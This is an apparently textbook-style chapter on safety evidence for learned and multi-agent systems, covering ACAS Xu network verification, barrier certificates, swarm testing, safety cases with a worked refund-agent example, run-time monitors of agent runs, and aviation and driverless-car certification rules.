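ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, shows the difference between proving a property of a network and proving a property of an encounter between aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its original lookup tables take up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained 45 small neural networks to replace them. Together, the networks need less than 3 MB.

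Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a method for proving properties of such networks. Each of the 45 has 300 units that either output zero or pass their input through. If every unit is fixed in one of these two states, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but there are 2^300 combinations of states. Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property. It starts with values that may break some of the units' rules and corrects them one at a time, considering a unit's two states separately only if that unit repeatedly needs correcting. Doing this for about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

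If no violating input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. The researchers checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks where it holds | Networks where it fails | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and slower: "clear of conflict" scores better than a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Intruder distant and slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
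| Intruder straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and moving away, but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties, each checked on one network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The property poorly described what the designers wanted, so a proof that it held would have been worth little. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that Reluplex doesn't strictly guarantee correct results, because it uses ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed.

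### ACAS Xu: properties of an encounter

Reluplex proved six properties of individual networks, including that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. The proof does not establish that the turn will prevent a collision, which depends on how fast both aircraft are flying, how they respond and what the networks advise in the following seconds.

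Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, therefore used reachability analysis, described earlier for a single underwater vehicle, to analyse the networks and the aircraft together. An encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet, and it counts as a failure if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. The researchers divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small boxes.

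For each box, they calculated where the aircraft could be in the next second, then every piece of advice the networks could give there. With five possible instructions a second, 20 seconds of flight allow about 95 trillion sequences, so the researchers merged similar regions to keep the calculation manageable. Merging makes the result less precise but never causes it to miss a possible collision. When they couldn't prove a box safe, they divided it into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to twice.

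After 12 days on a 24-core computer, the verification had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The other 9.7% may include real collisions, or the approximations may have been too loose to prove those states safe. If every starting state were equally likely, the probability of a collision would be at most 9.7%, which is far too high to support certification. A developer could still use the result to switch to a more cautious controller in the unproven cases, most of which involve an intruder approaching from ahead on the left or right.

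The proof assumes that both aircraft are at the same altitude, that one flies at 700 feet per second and the other at 600, and that the intruder never turns. The intruder therefore makes no decisions. The researchers left encounters between several aircraft equipped with ACAS Xu to future work.

A later attempt covered all valid starting states and speeds. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a method that rounds the aircraft's state before passing it to a network, so that the network behaves like a large table. The analysis works backwards from collisions to check whether any valid starting state leads to one. It found many such states, and the original networks, without the rounding, also led to near mid-air collisions in these scenarios. These occurred even with perfect sensors and manoeuvring, and at more extreme speeds than those found by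 random simulation. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't apply to the table-based system, but it shows that a network can satisfy many sensible properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

### Barrier certificates for many agents

A barrier certificate is a function h of the system's state that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. Proving that h can never cross zero shows that a system starting in a safe state will stay safe, without following every possible path.

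Suppose two robots must stay at least 1 metre apart, and let h be the gap between them minus 1 metre. Require that

dh/dt ≥ −0.5h.

When the gap between the robots is 5 metres, they may close it at up to 2 metres per second. This limit drops as the gap shrinks, reaching 0.1 metres per second at 1.2 metres, so the gap never falls below 1 metre. A controller enforces such a condition at run time using a control barrier function. A designer can add such a controller to a learned policy, where it changes the policy's chosen action only when that action would break the condition.

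Each pair of agents needs its own condition. The number of pairs grows from 45 for ten agents to 4,950 for a hundred, which is much slower than the growth in the number of joint states. However, there may be no action that satisfies all the conditions at once. For example, a robot with others closing in from both sides can't move away from one without approaching the other.

*Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju, 2025) combines pairwise conditions with simulation. Its version of h adds a term for whether two nearby agents are steering apart. At each step, the controller searches for the smallest control effort that satisfies every pair's condition.

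Without disturbances, the theorem guarantees that every pair stays safe indefinitely. It applies to control-affine dynamics, in which an agent's motion may depend on its state in complicated ways but must depend linearly on its control inputs. All the agents must start safe and use the controller, and a permitted action must exist at every moment. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a human driver who ignores the conditions.

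For disturbances of limited size, such as gusts of wind below a known strength, the conditions need an extra margin larger than the greatest effect the disturbances can have. The researchers then simulate many runs, measure the share that violate a safety threshold, and calculate an upper bound on the true violation probability using the importance sampling formula given earlier, with every weight equal to 1. The bound applies only to runs of the same length as those simulated, with starting positions and disturbances drawn in the same way.

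The experiments used two or three agents, with 50 runs of five simulated seconds for each bound and 90% confidence. At the highest noise level, about 10% of the three-agent runs were violations, meaning that the safety margin fell below 10% of the largest margin observed, not necessarily that agents collided. Five violations in 50 runs give a bound of 35%, while the standard binomial formula gives about 18%. The paper's table lists an average bound of 16.2% for this case, partly because the paper defines that average without the measured share of violations, which the theorem includes. With 50 runs, the bound can't be lower than 14%, even if there are no violations.

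The noise-free theorem is the stronger part of the method, and the simulations support only a weak claim about noise. Margapuri and colleagues tested only a few agents to keep the computation manageable, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a large swarm.

### Checking a swarm's model against real robots

Any method requires checking that the model matches the real system. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this at the University of Bristol with five robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom. They call the approach corroborative because it compares formal models, two simulators and real robots. The robots followed hand-written rules. One safety requirement, taken from the team's own assurance process for swarms, was that no robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit.

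The formal model has six states, such as searching for an item or avoiding an obstacle while searching. It counts how many robots are in each state instead of tracking each robot. Five robots have 7,776 joint states but only 252 possible sets of counts. For 50 robots, counting reduces about 10^39 joint states to 3.5 million sets of counts. The counts don't include where the robots are, so the researchers added simulation data on when any robot was in the red zone.

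That data came from 1,000 runs of a simple simulator and 10 runs of a detailed one, each lasting 200 seconds. Five further trials used real robots, with cameras tracking their positions.

Robots entered the red zone in both simulators and in the real trials, so the swarm broke the rule. A robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 time steps in the model built from the simple simulator and for 46 in the model built from the detailed one. In the real trials, the average was 73 of 200 seconds. The detailed simulator underestimated some other problems even more. For example, more than one robot was in the buffer area around the red zone for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 seconds in reality.

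Five real trials are too few to measure these times precisely, and the cameras lost 10% to 21% of the position data. The researchers expected some differences between the simulation and the real trials because the robots move at random and small errors in the simulation accumulate. But all three of the times they compared were longer in the real trials, so the detailed simulator may have consistently underestimated them.

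The team built the formal models from simulation data, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence. A behaviour that never occurs in the simulator will be missing from the model too. Building the model still helped the team find that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their jobs, which could leave them dodging each other indefinitely. The verification engineers also noticed that this simulator had no state for dropping off an item, so a robot that had picked one up went straight back to searching. The designers then added that state.

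## Turning estimates into a safety argument

Tests, simulations and proofs each support a narrow statement, such as "this network mislabels at most 1 image in 40,000". These statements don't establish on their own that a system is safe enough to use, so engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

In Dong and colleagues' notation, a safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the top claim is usually that the system is acceptably safe. An argument explains why narrower claims, or evidence such as test records, support a broader claim. Any assumption an argument relies on becomes a side-claim that needs its own support. Failure probabilities appear near the bottom of the safety case, where the claims are precise enough to test.

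### From a hazard to a target for one component

Dong and colleagues work through such a case for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. A neural network recognises the objects, and their cell-by-cell method, described earlier, estimates how often the network is wrong. Since "acceptably safe" is too vague to test, they claim instead that the vehicle meets a list of safety requirements. The side-claim is that the list is complete and that meeting it is enough for acceptable safety.

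Experts draw up the list using a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. They apply guide words such as "no value", "wrong value" and "too late" to each flow of data in the design. For the flow from the recognition network to the path planner, "wrong value" means a misclassified object. The vehicle might then steer erratically, come too close to a pipeline or hit it. Possible remedies include acoustic guidance and keeping further away when the network is uncertain. A remedy can create new requirements, so the experts repeat the study.

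The researchers then link each cause to its consequences through a chain of events and join the chains into a fault tree. The top event is the loss of a safe distance, and misclassification is one of the basic events at the bottom.

The fault tree needs a target for its top event. Dong and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of the human divers and remote operators who do this work now, but they set no number and warn that data on that record may be lacking.

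To continue the allocation with an invented target, suppose the vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance on 1 mission in 1,000, and the team assigns half of that to misclassification. If acoustic guidance fails to prevent the harm 1 time in 50, independently of the network, the network can mislead the planner on at most 0.0005/0.02 = 2.5% of missions. If each mission has 1,000 images and a single error is enough to mislead the planner, that allows about 1 error in 40,000 images. The team then compares this figure with the network's estimated error rate. If the network is worse, the developers can retrain it or improve the acoustic guidance.

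The conversion from missions to images and the estimation method both assume that errors on successive images are independent. But consecutive images of the same pipeline are nearly identical, so errors will tend to come in runs. If only a run of errors would mislead the planner, the team needs to know how often such runs occur, which the error rate per image doesn't show.

### Hazards that no agent owns

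The allocation depends on another side-claim, that the fault tree includes everything that matters. Dong and colleagues do not develop this claim, which is the step in the argument most likely to fail when there are several agents.

Suppose a warehouse owner will tolerate a blocked fire exit on 1 shift in 1,000, and allows each of two robot suppliers half of that. Each supplier shows that its robot breaks down in front of the exit on fewer than 1 shift in 2,000. But when the two robots meet beside the exit, they get stuck, like the delivery robots in the corridor described earlier. This blocks the exit on 1 shift in 20. Both suppliers have met their targets, and neither was required to look for this hazard.

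Applying the guide words might not have revealed it either. Analysts use them in a hazard and operability study to look for departures from what the designers intended, and here every message could be correct and on time.

The owner could reserve part of the target for interaction and make someone responsible for it. The evidence would then have to come from the robots working together. Showing that interaction blocks the exit on fewer than 1 shift in 4,000, a quarter of the target, takes 11,982 shifts without a failure. Showing that the whole system meets the full target takes only 2,995 such shifts, and that test also covers breakdowns. A separate claim about interaction is therefore most useful when the design can support it. For example, the owner could give one robot priority and use model checking to show that the two can't block each other.

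### AERoS: requirements for a whole swarm

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from requirements on the group instead of dividing a target among its members. It adapts AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring components that learn from labelled data before use. AERoS keeps the six stages but replaces learning with emergence, meaning group behaviour that arises from interactions rather than direct programming. Each stage produces part of the safety case. The example is the cloakroom swarm from the previous section, which would look after jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

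In the scoping stage, the team describes the robots, the room and the hazards, such as blocked paths. The robots have cameras and laser sensors and learn about their neighbours over Bluetooth, so no robot can observe the whole swarm. The team considers how one robot's failure could spread through its neighbours, then writes safety requirements for the swarm as a whole.

The requirements stage turns these into measurable limits. In 1,000 seconds, the robots may come within 2 metres of a person fewer than 10 times in total when all of them work, and fewer than 20 times when some are faulty. Several limits apply to specific partial failures, such as when half of the robots lose the motors on half of their wheels. A safety engineer reviewed the limits, and the researchers checked all but one in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square, but report no results.

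Some limits would be almost impossible to verify. The swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision a day, and communication faults in 10% of the robots must raise that rate by less than 0.1%. To make the sampling error as small as that increase, testers would have to record about two million collisions with the faults and two million without. At one collision a day, recording each set would take more than 5,000 years.

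The data stage requires tests that match the place of use, include faults and cover a range of environments. It also requires the same number of simulation runs in each test environment. This helps find failures in unusual conditions, but the results don't follow the operational profile, so an assessor has to reweight them to estimate a failure probability.

In the model stage, developers then create the rules that each robot follows, by hand or by a method such as artificial evolution, and test whether the desired group behaviour emerges. In the verification stage, they choose a method to suit each requirement. Simulation or physical trials suit the motor faults better than a formal model does, because the effects of a faulty wheel are hard to describe mathematically. Before deployment, the team lists the differences it expects between tests and real use. It then tries the swarm somewhere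 controlled, such as a storage area away from emergency routes, with a way to shut down every robot at once.

One requirement for the group is that fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery area at any given time. A robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving. As evidence, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a probabilistic model of how long robots stay in each state, along with monitors that detect robots that have stopped for too long. In a swarm of ten or fewer, a single robot stationary outside the delivery area violates the requirement. Robots that endlessly dodge each other would meet it, even though they deliver no jackets to guests.

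The rule also has no probability attached. A team could treat each evening as one demand and any breach of the rule as a failure. Then 2,995 simulated evenings without a failure would support a limit of failures in 1 evening in 1,000, but only for the simulator. In the group's later trials, described in the previous section, real robots spent longer in a forbidden zone than either simulator predicted.

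AERoS doesn't combine its requirements into a probability of harm or measure confidence that the list of hazards is complete. It also doesn't cover robots that learn, and suggests adding AMLAS for them. A team with learned agents would then have one safety argument for each network and another for the group, and retraining a network could invalidate the evidence for both its own argument and the group's.

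### An argument for three agents

Suppose a shop uses three language-model agents to handle refund requests. Assessors A and B, from different vendors, each work out the refund due. A third agent, the payer, pays if their answers match and otherwise passes the request to an employee. The safety argument's top claim is that at most 1% of requests lead to a wrong automatic payment, provided that requests resemble those of the past three months and all three agents stay at their current versions.

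To support the claim, the shop draws 2,000 past requests at random and has employees work out the correct refunds. In this invented test, A is wrong on 80 requests and B on 100, including 8 on which both are wrong. The payer makes no mistakes.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Profile: the sample represents future requests | Random draw from three months of logs | Customers may change their requests once they learn what gets paid |
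| Agents: A is wrong on about 4% of requests, B on about 5%, and the payer on at most 0.18% | 80, 100 and 0 errors in 2,000 requests | Employees may have marked some answers wrongly |
| Dependence: A and B are both wrong on at most 0.79% | 8 joint errors in 2,000 requests | A vendor may update its model |
| Interaction: A and B can't influence each other | Separate sessions with no shared files | There may be an overlooked channel, such as notes on a customer's account |
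| Combination rule: a wrong payment requires both assessors to be wrong, or the payer | Review of the design, and tests with planted errors | An assessor may not answer at all |

The limits of 0.18% and 0.79% each have 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Their sum is 0.97%, just within the top claim. The sum is slightly cautious because a request goes to an employee if A and B give different wrong answers.

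The joint test is essential. If the assessors' errors were independent, we would expect about 4 joint errors instead of 8. If the shop knew only the individual error rates, it would have to allow for B being wrong every time A is. The joint error rate could then be as high as 4%, which would rule out the claim.

Whether the subclaim on interaction holds depends on the design. Suppose an earlier version of the payer showed the assessors each other's answers when they disagreed and asked them to reconsider. Exactly one assessor was wrong on 164 requests. If the correct one switched to the wrong answer a tenth of the time, there would be about 16 more wrong payments, for a total of 24, or 1.2%. Testing the agents separately would not reveal these extra errors. Sending disagreements to an employee prevents them, but the employees' mistakes then need a separate argument.

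Missing answers could also invalidate the claim. If A were unavailable for 3% of requests and the payer relied on B alone, B's 5% error rate would add 0.15 percentage points and raise the limit to 1.12%. The payer therefore has to refer those requests to an employee too.

If the shop ran the whole system on the same 2,000 requests and found 8 wrong payments, the 95% limit would be 0.72%, which is lower than 0.97%. Dividing the claim gives a somewhat looser limit, but it shows which evidence an update affects. For instance, if the shop replaces the payer, it can keep the results on joint errors, because the assessors get no input from the payer.

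The 95% covers only sampling error. Suppose an assessor also has a 5% doubt about the profile, another 5% about the separation of the agents and another 5% about the combination rule. Adding the test's 5% gives a total doubt of up to 20%, so confidence in the top claim could be as low as 80%. This sum loosely treats the test's confidence level as a degree of belief. A larger sample would reduce only the doubt from sampling error. A cap on the size of automatic payments would limit the harm whichever subclaim turned out to be false.

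### Evidence gathered in operation

Some of these doubts concern what happens after release, so developers also monitor systems in use. One kind of monitor passes each agent's uncertainty through a network to estimate the risk for the whole task.

In the insurance workflow of Custers and Aslansefat, corrupted data barely changed the confidence score, as described earlier for Llama 3.1. With Qwen2.5, confidence averaged 60% on clean data and 58% on corrupted data, and it was slightly above the clean average on both datasets with corrupted labels. In their reviews, the agents detected 90% of the planted errors, but the monitor's score barely reflected this. In another test, making the models' output less random raised the workflow's confidence from 59% to 87%, but a less random model can also repeat a mistake more consistently. Custers and Aslansefat say that the network does not prove an output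 correct.

Donaldson and colleagues measured how well their network ranked answers by risk. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.56 and 0.61 with two models on StrategyQA, and 0.72 with both on HotpotQA. A simpler monitor prompts the answering agent to state whether it is sure and uses the probability the agent assigns to "yes". It scored slightly higher than the network on StrategyQA and slightly lower on HotpotQA. With 200 questions per benchmark, these differences are too small to show that the network improves on the simpler monitor.

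*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) describes a method that can include the revisions both of these networks leave out, because it treats each output at each step as a separate point in the network. The method estimates the probability of error at every point during a single run.

Another kind of monitor learns from records of past runs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Discern*, trained language models to read an unfinished run and predict whether it would fail. In one coding task, a testing agent replaced another agent's correct function with a wrong one. The monitor flagged the run at that step, two steps before the software test failed.

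The researchers trained the monitor on difficult cases, which they created by adjusting its internal weights to increase its errors on recorded runs. They had first tried editing the records, but the original labels no longer applied after the edits. When they resumed failed runs after an edit, 86% of the runs they could verify succeeded.

Versions based on two Qwen3 models classified about 91% of runs correctly on AFTraj-2K, a set of multi-agent runs in mathematics, coding and tool use. Their accuracy was 88% and 90% on StepShield, a set of agent runs for safety monitoring. Most of this accuracy came from ordinary training on labelled runs. In the one comparison without the difficult cases, the models still reached 90% and 91% on AFTraj-2K, and 85% and 88% on StepShield.

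These figures come from test sets in which about half of the runs failed, judging by the published percentages. When the researchers set the monitor to catch 95% of failures, it also flagged between 32% and 53% of successful runs. If a system failed on 1% of its runs and the monitor flagged only 32% of the successful ones, then in 10,000 runs it would catch 95 of the 100 failures and flag about 3,200 successful runs. Only about one alarm in 34 would indicate a real failure.

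A system that stopped every flagged run would reduce its undetected failures from 1% to 0.05%, but it would also abandon about a third of its work. Whether that makes it safer depends on whether stopping is harmless. The monitor also becomes part of the safety case and needs its own evidence. It may err on the same runs as the agents, especially if they share a base model, and updating the agents may produce failures unlike those the monitor was trained on. Zhang and colleagues warn that the monitor's predictions do not certify that a run is safe.

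The number of alarms is also a poor measure of how often a system fails. With these detection rates, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the estimated failure rate by about 1.6 points, which is more than the 1% failure rate being estimated. The alarms are more useful for choosing which runs people should check. Checking flagged runs would find nearly three times as many failures per check as checking runs at random. The team can correct for the overrepresentation of flagged runs by weighting the results, as in importance sampling, as long as it also checks some unflagged runs.

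*CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors usually report only whether a system has broken a constraint, with no measure of confidence in its failure probability. They also rarely account for how often each operating context occurs. Simple counts can still help check the assumptions behind a claim. In the refund example, the assessors disagreed on about 8% of requests. If that rose to 15%, either the requests or the agents would have changed, and the shop would have to test again. A fall could be more dangerous, because an update that made A and B more alike would make them disagree less often and make the same mistakes more often. The shop would notice these shared mistakes only if employees also checked a random sample of the payments on which A and B agreed.

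## What certification authorities accept

In many industries, a developer must satisfy a public authority before a system can be used. Some authorities judge the design, and others judge how a particular company plans to use it. For some products, the developer makes the judgement itself. These differences affect whether anyone outside the company examines how the agents in a multi-agent system influence each other.

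### Products, operations and declarations

To certify a product, an authority examines its design and decides whether it meets a published standard. If it does, the manufacturer can build any number of copies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify aircraft and their equipment this way.

An authority that approves operations allows one operator to do a specific job under stated conditions. In California, for example, a driverless-taxi company needs permits from two state agencies to carry paying passengers. Such an authority can consider the number of agents. In August 2023, after incidents in San Francisco, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

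With a declaration, the developer decides whether its product complies and takes legal responsibility for that decision. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards this way, and the government can order a recall if a vehicle does not comply. Certification by an authority and declaration by the developer can exist in the same field, as with ground-based air traffic equipment, where EASA has specifications for both certification and declarations of design compliance.

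Aviation authorities have traditionally certified the aircraft and licensed the pilot separately, which no longer works when software makes the pilot's decisions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher et al., 2020) proposes dividing an autonomous system into three layers. The lowest reacts to the surroundings, the middle one follows explicit rules such as traffic law, and the top one handles situations that the rules don't settle. Certifying the lowest layer resembles certifying an ordinary control system, but the top layer does work that authorities used to leave to a licensed human.

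### The evidence for ACAS X

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a useful precedent because its behaviour comes from computer optimisation and two aircraft carrying it respond to each other. It did not learn from data, so its approval shows how authorities treat interacting agents but not how they would treat trained ones.

Standards committees at RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, made the first decision. Their members include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. According to Katz and colleagues, the design team regularly presented its safety and alert figures to these committees, and outside groups often check such figures independently. Once the members agreed, the two bodies published a standard that includes the decision logic as computer code. The FAA then issued an order in which it told manufacturers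 how to build equipment to that standard. A manufacturer still needs approval to install the equipment on a given type of aircraft, and separate FAA guidance covers training and procedures.

The main safety figure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

Both probabilities come from simulating the same set of encounters. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS, the older system, reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both carry it and both pilots follow its instructions. The corresponding risk ratios are 0.125 and 0.016.

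A risk ratio is a numerical reliability claim, but not a probability of failure on demand. Converting it to an absolute risk requires knowing how often aircraft would nearly collide without the system. If that happened once in 100,000 flight hours, a ratio of 0.016 would leave 1.6 near collisions per 10 million hours. The ratio also combines near collisions that the system causes with those it fails to prevent. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 simulated encounters would end in a near collision without the system. If the system prevents 900 of these but causes 20 in encounters that would have been safe, 120 occur and the ratio is 0.12. The committee has to look at individual encounters to find the 20 that the system caused.

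Developers also count alerts, especially alerts in encounters that were never dangerous. They track how often the system demands a large change in vertical speed, reverses its own instruction or makes the aircraft cross in altitude. Katz and colleagues explain that unnecessary alerts tire pilots and make them trust the system less. This matters for safety because the risk ratio depends on pilots obeying. Suppose each pilot independently ignores 10% of instructions, and an aircraft whose pilot does so is no safer than one without the system. With both aircraft equipped, the remaining risk is then

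0.81/62 + 0.18/8 + 0.01 = 4.6%

of the original, nearly three times the 1.6% that remains if both pilots always obey.

Katz and colleagues say that scripted encounters in flight tests, like those described earlier, are not meant to demonstrate that a system meets its safety requirements. In a later evaluation, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. That evaluation led to changes in the early warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

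No flight trial of practical length could have measured the collision rate. Jet transports have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and all the world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year. If all of them had taken part in the nine-month evaluation, the expected number of collisions would still have been below 0.1. The authorities therefore accepted simulation as the main evidence on safety, and they continue to collect evidence from aircraft in service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X instructs a pilot to manoeuvre, it broadcasts a report that regulators and researchers can analyse.

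### How two equipped aircraft coordinate

If two aircraft both climb to avoid each other, they may still collide. TCAS and ACAS X prevent this by making the aircraft choose in a fixed order. The aircraft with the lower transponder identification number chooses first and sends one of the messages described earlier, such as "do not climb". The second aircraft can then choose any instruction that obeys the message.

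The designers could have had the aircraft share all their sensor data and calculate the best pair of manoeuvres together. Katz and colleagues say that having the aircraft choose one after the other gives a suboptimal result but needs less communication and computing. ACAS X uses the same messages as TCAS, so aircraft with different systems can also coordinate, as they will have to for many years.

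Sideways manoeuvres are more complicated. Two aircraft that meet head-on should turn in the same direction, such as both to the right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, therefore uses a second optimised table to choose the message.

The common standard also removes much of the uncertainty about other agents. Unlike carmakers, who have no common planner, competing manufacturers of this equipment all implement the published logic, so an assessor knows how a neighbouring aircraft's system will choose.

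Procedures cover part of the interaction between people and the collision-avoidance system. Pilots must follow the system when its instructions conflict with an air traffic controller's, and the controller must stop directing an aircraft once the crew reports that it is responding to a system instruction. These rules address the conflict that contributed to the Überlingen collision.

In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., even though the collision-avoidance system TCAS performed as intended, according to Katz and colleagues. They see the accident as a reason to complete ACAS Xr, which will extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

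### What a learned replacement would have to show

A neural network trained to replace the ACAS X logic would presumably have to match its risk ratio and alert rates. It would also need evidence that the simulation had not overstated its performance. The ACAS X developers optimised the logic table using a simple mathematical model of how other aircraft move, then tested it on encounters based on radar tracks. Optimisation and testing were not fully separate, because the team spent 15 months adjusting the logic in response to test results. A network trained directly on the test encounters could learn to exploit errors in the simulator, so the authority would need encounters that the developers had never used.

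The network would also have to work with the older systems. With TCAS, ACAS X and the learned system all in service, and either aircraft in an encounter able to choose first, there would be nine pairings to test. An average over all of them could hide a serious problem. If 10% of aircraft had the learned system, about 1% of encounters would be between two aircraft that both had it. If the risk ratio were 0.5 in those encounters and 0.016 in all others, the average would be only 0.021. It would rise to 0.5 as airlines replaced the older systems with the learned one. An authority should therefore judge each pairing separately, including those that are rare at first.

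Coordination messages are easier to handle. ACAS X obeys them by penalising forbidden manoeuvres very heavily, and a designer could get a similar effect by placing a filter outside the network. The filter would guarantee that the aircraft obeyed the message, but not that the remaining choices were good. An encounter between three aircraft could still produce contradictory messages.

Updates would probably be the largest practical difficulty. Katz and colleagues say that even small changes to TCAS need extensive analysis before approval, because changing one rule can have effects that are hard to predict. A manufacturer can update ACAS X by loading a new table, but the developers have to repeat the simulations for each change to the logic. After retraining a network, the developers would have to repeat both the simulations and any proofs about the network. Katz and colleagues expect that systems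 using machine learning will need new regulatory processes that consider the broader system around them.

### Europe's proposals for aviation

EASA is writing such rules, starting with systems that keep a person involved. In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels by the role of the human user. At Level 1, the AI helps a person understand a situation or make a decision. At Level 2, it can act automatically while a person oversees it and works with it. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. (Level 0 covers background analysis that has no link to decisions.)

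EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as saying that the proposal covers "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will connect these standards to the existing rules for each part of aviation, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

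EASA is exploring more autonomous systems in a separate concept paper. In June 2026, it released a proposed Issue 03 of that paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3. Some of the operations Issue 03 considers would have no human user present, even remotely. Concept papers are not binding. EASA said in the previous issue that the document was not definitive guidance, but that the agency could apply it to an individual project through a certification review item. Until the formal rules are ready, a developer can therefore use such a paper to see what EASA is likely to ask for.

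In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", clearly linked to the aviation safety assessment, with more evidence where the risk is higher. The paper sets no reliability figure for learned components, but a developer would still need numbers wherever the safety assessment has numerical targets. For conventional software, authorities usually accept a rigorous development process instead of a measured failure probability. EASA extends this idea to training, and asks how the developer selected and labelled the data and whether the data represent real use.

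The paper's discussion of interaction concentrates on people and AI. It discusses whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions and warns that putting a person in the loop is not enough. It doesn't cover how several learned agents affect each other. That omission will become harder to avoid addressing as the rules reach other areas, because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the rulemaking, also covers drones, air taxis and the traffic services that will manage drones in shared airspace.

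A developer could include other agents in the declared operational domain. If the domain is described only by weather, airspace and traffic density, a drone could remain inside it after every neighbouring drone had received new software. If the description also named the other systems and their versions, such an update would count as a change of domain, and the developer would have to show that the old evidence still applied. The paper includes questions about monitoring and managing changes after deployment, and it lists model updates among the changes a system may be sensitive to.

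mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes a Level 3 option in which an independent system takes over the human's task of monitoring the AI. If that system were also learned, an assessor would need to know how often both fail on the same demand, just as for two voting agents.

### Driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, adding identical rules to two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, countries that have accepted the rules also accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China take part through the 1998 agreement, which doesn't include this mutual recognition. The secretary of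 the UNECE working party expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date about a month after adoption.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. Their evidence must include simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and the simulators must meet credibility criteria. Manufacturers also need an audited process for managing safety throughout the system's life.

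The standard of a competent driver implies a comparison, but neither news report gives a numerical limit. If the limit were the human rate used earlier, one fatal crash per million hours, a manufacturer would need three million hours of driving without a fatal crash. The Korea Herald reports that private fleets in China and the United States had 8,000 robotaxis. At ten hours a day each, these could together drive three million hours in under six weeks, but they belong to several companies and use different software. Evidence about fatal crashes will therefore come mostly after approval, from the monitoring and reporting that the rules require.

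Approval under the 1958 agreement normally applies to a vehicle design, not a fleet. The requirements described in the two reports concern the driving system and its manufacturer, and neither report mentions a test of many driverless cars acting together. Road trials provide evidence on interaction with human drivers, but they can't reproduce a city full of driverless cars, where the approved vehicles may eventually operate. The 8,000 robotaxis were spread over more than two dozen cities, an average of at most about 330 per city. The International Energy Agency forecasts at least 700,000 in no more than 80 major cities by 2035, an average of at least 8,750 per city.

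Monitoring after approval could detect problems that appear as the number of cars grows, provided that manufacturers report an event involving several cars as one event. If 50 cars blocked a junction while waiting for remote help, 50 separate reports of a short delay would not show the blockage. A city or state that issues operating permits could also require companies to deploy their cars in stages.

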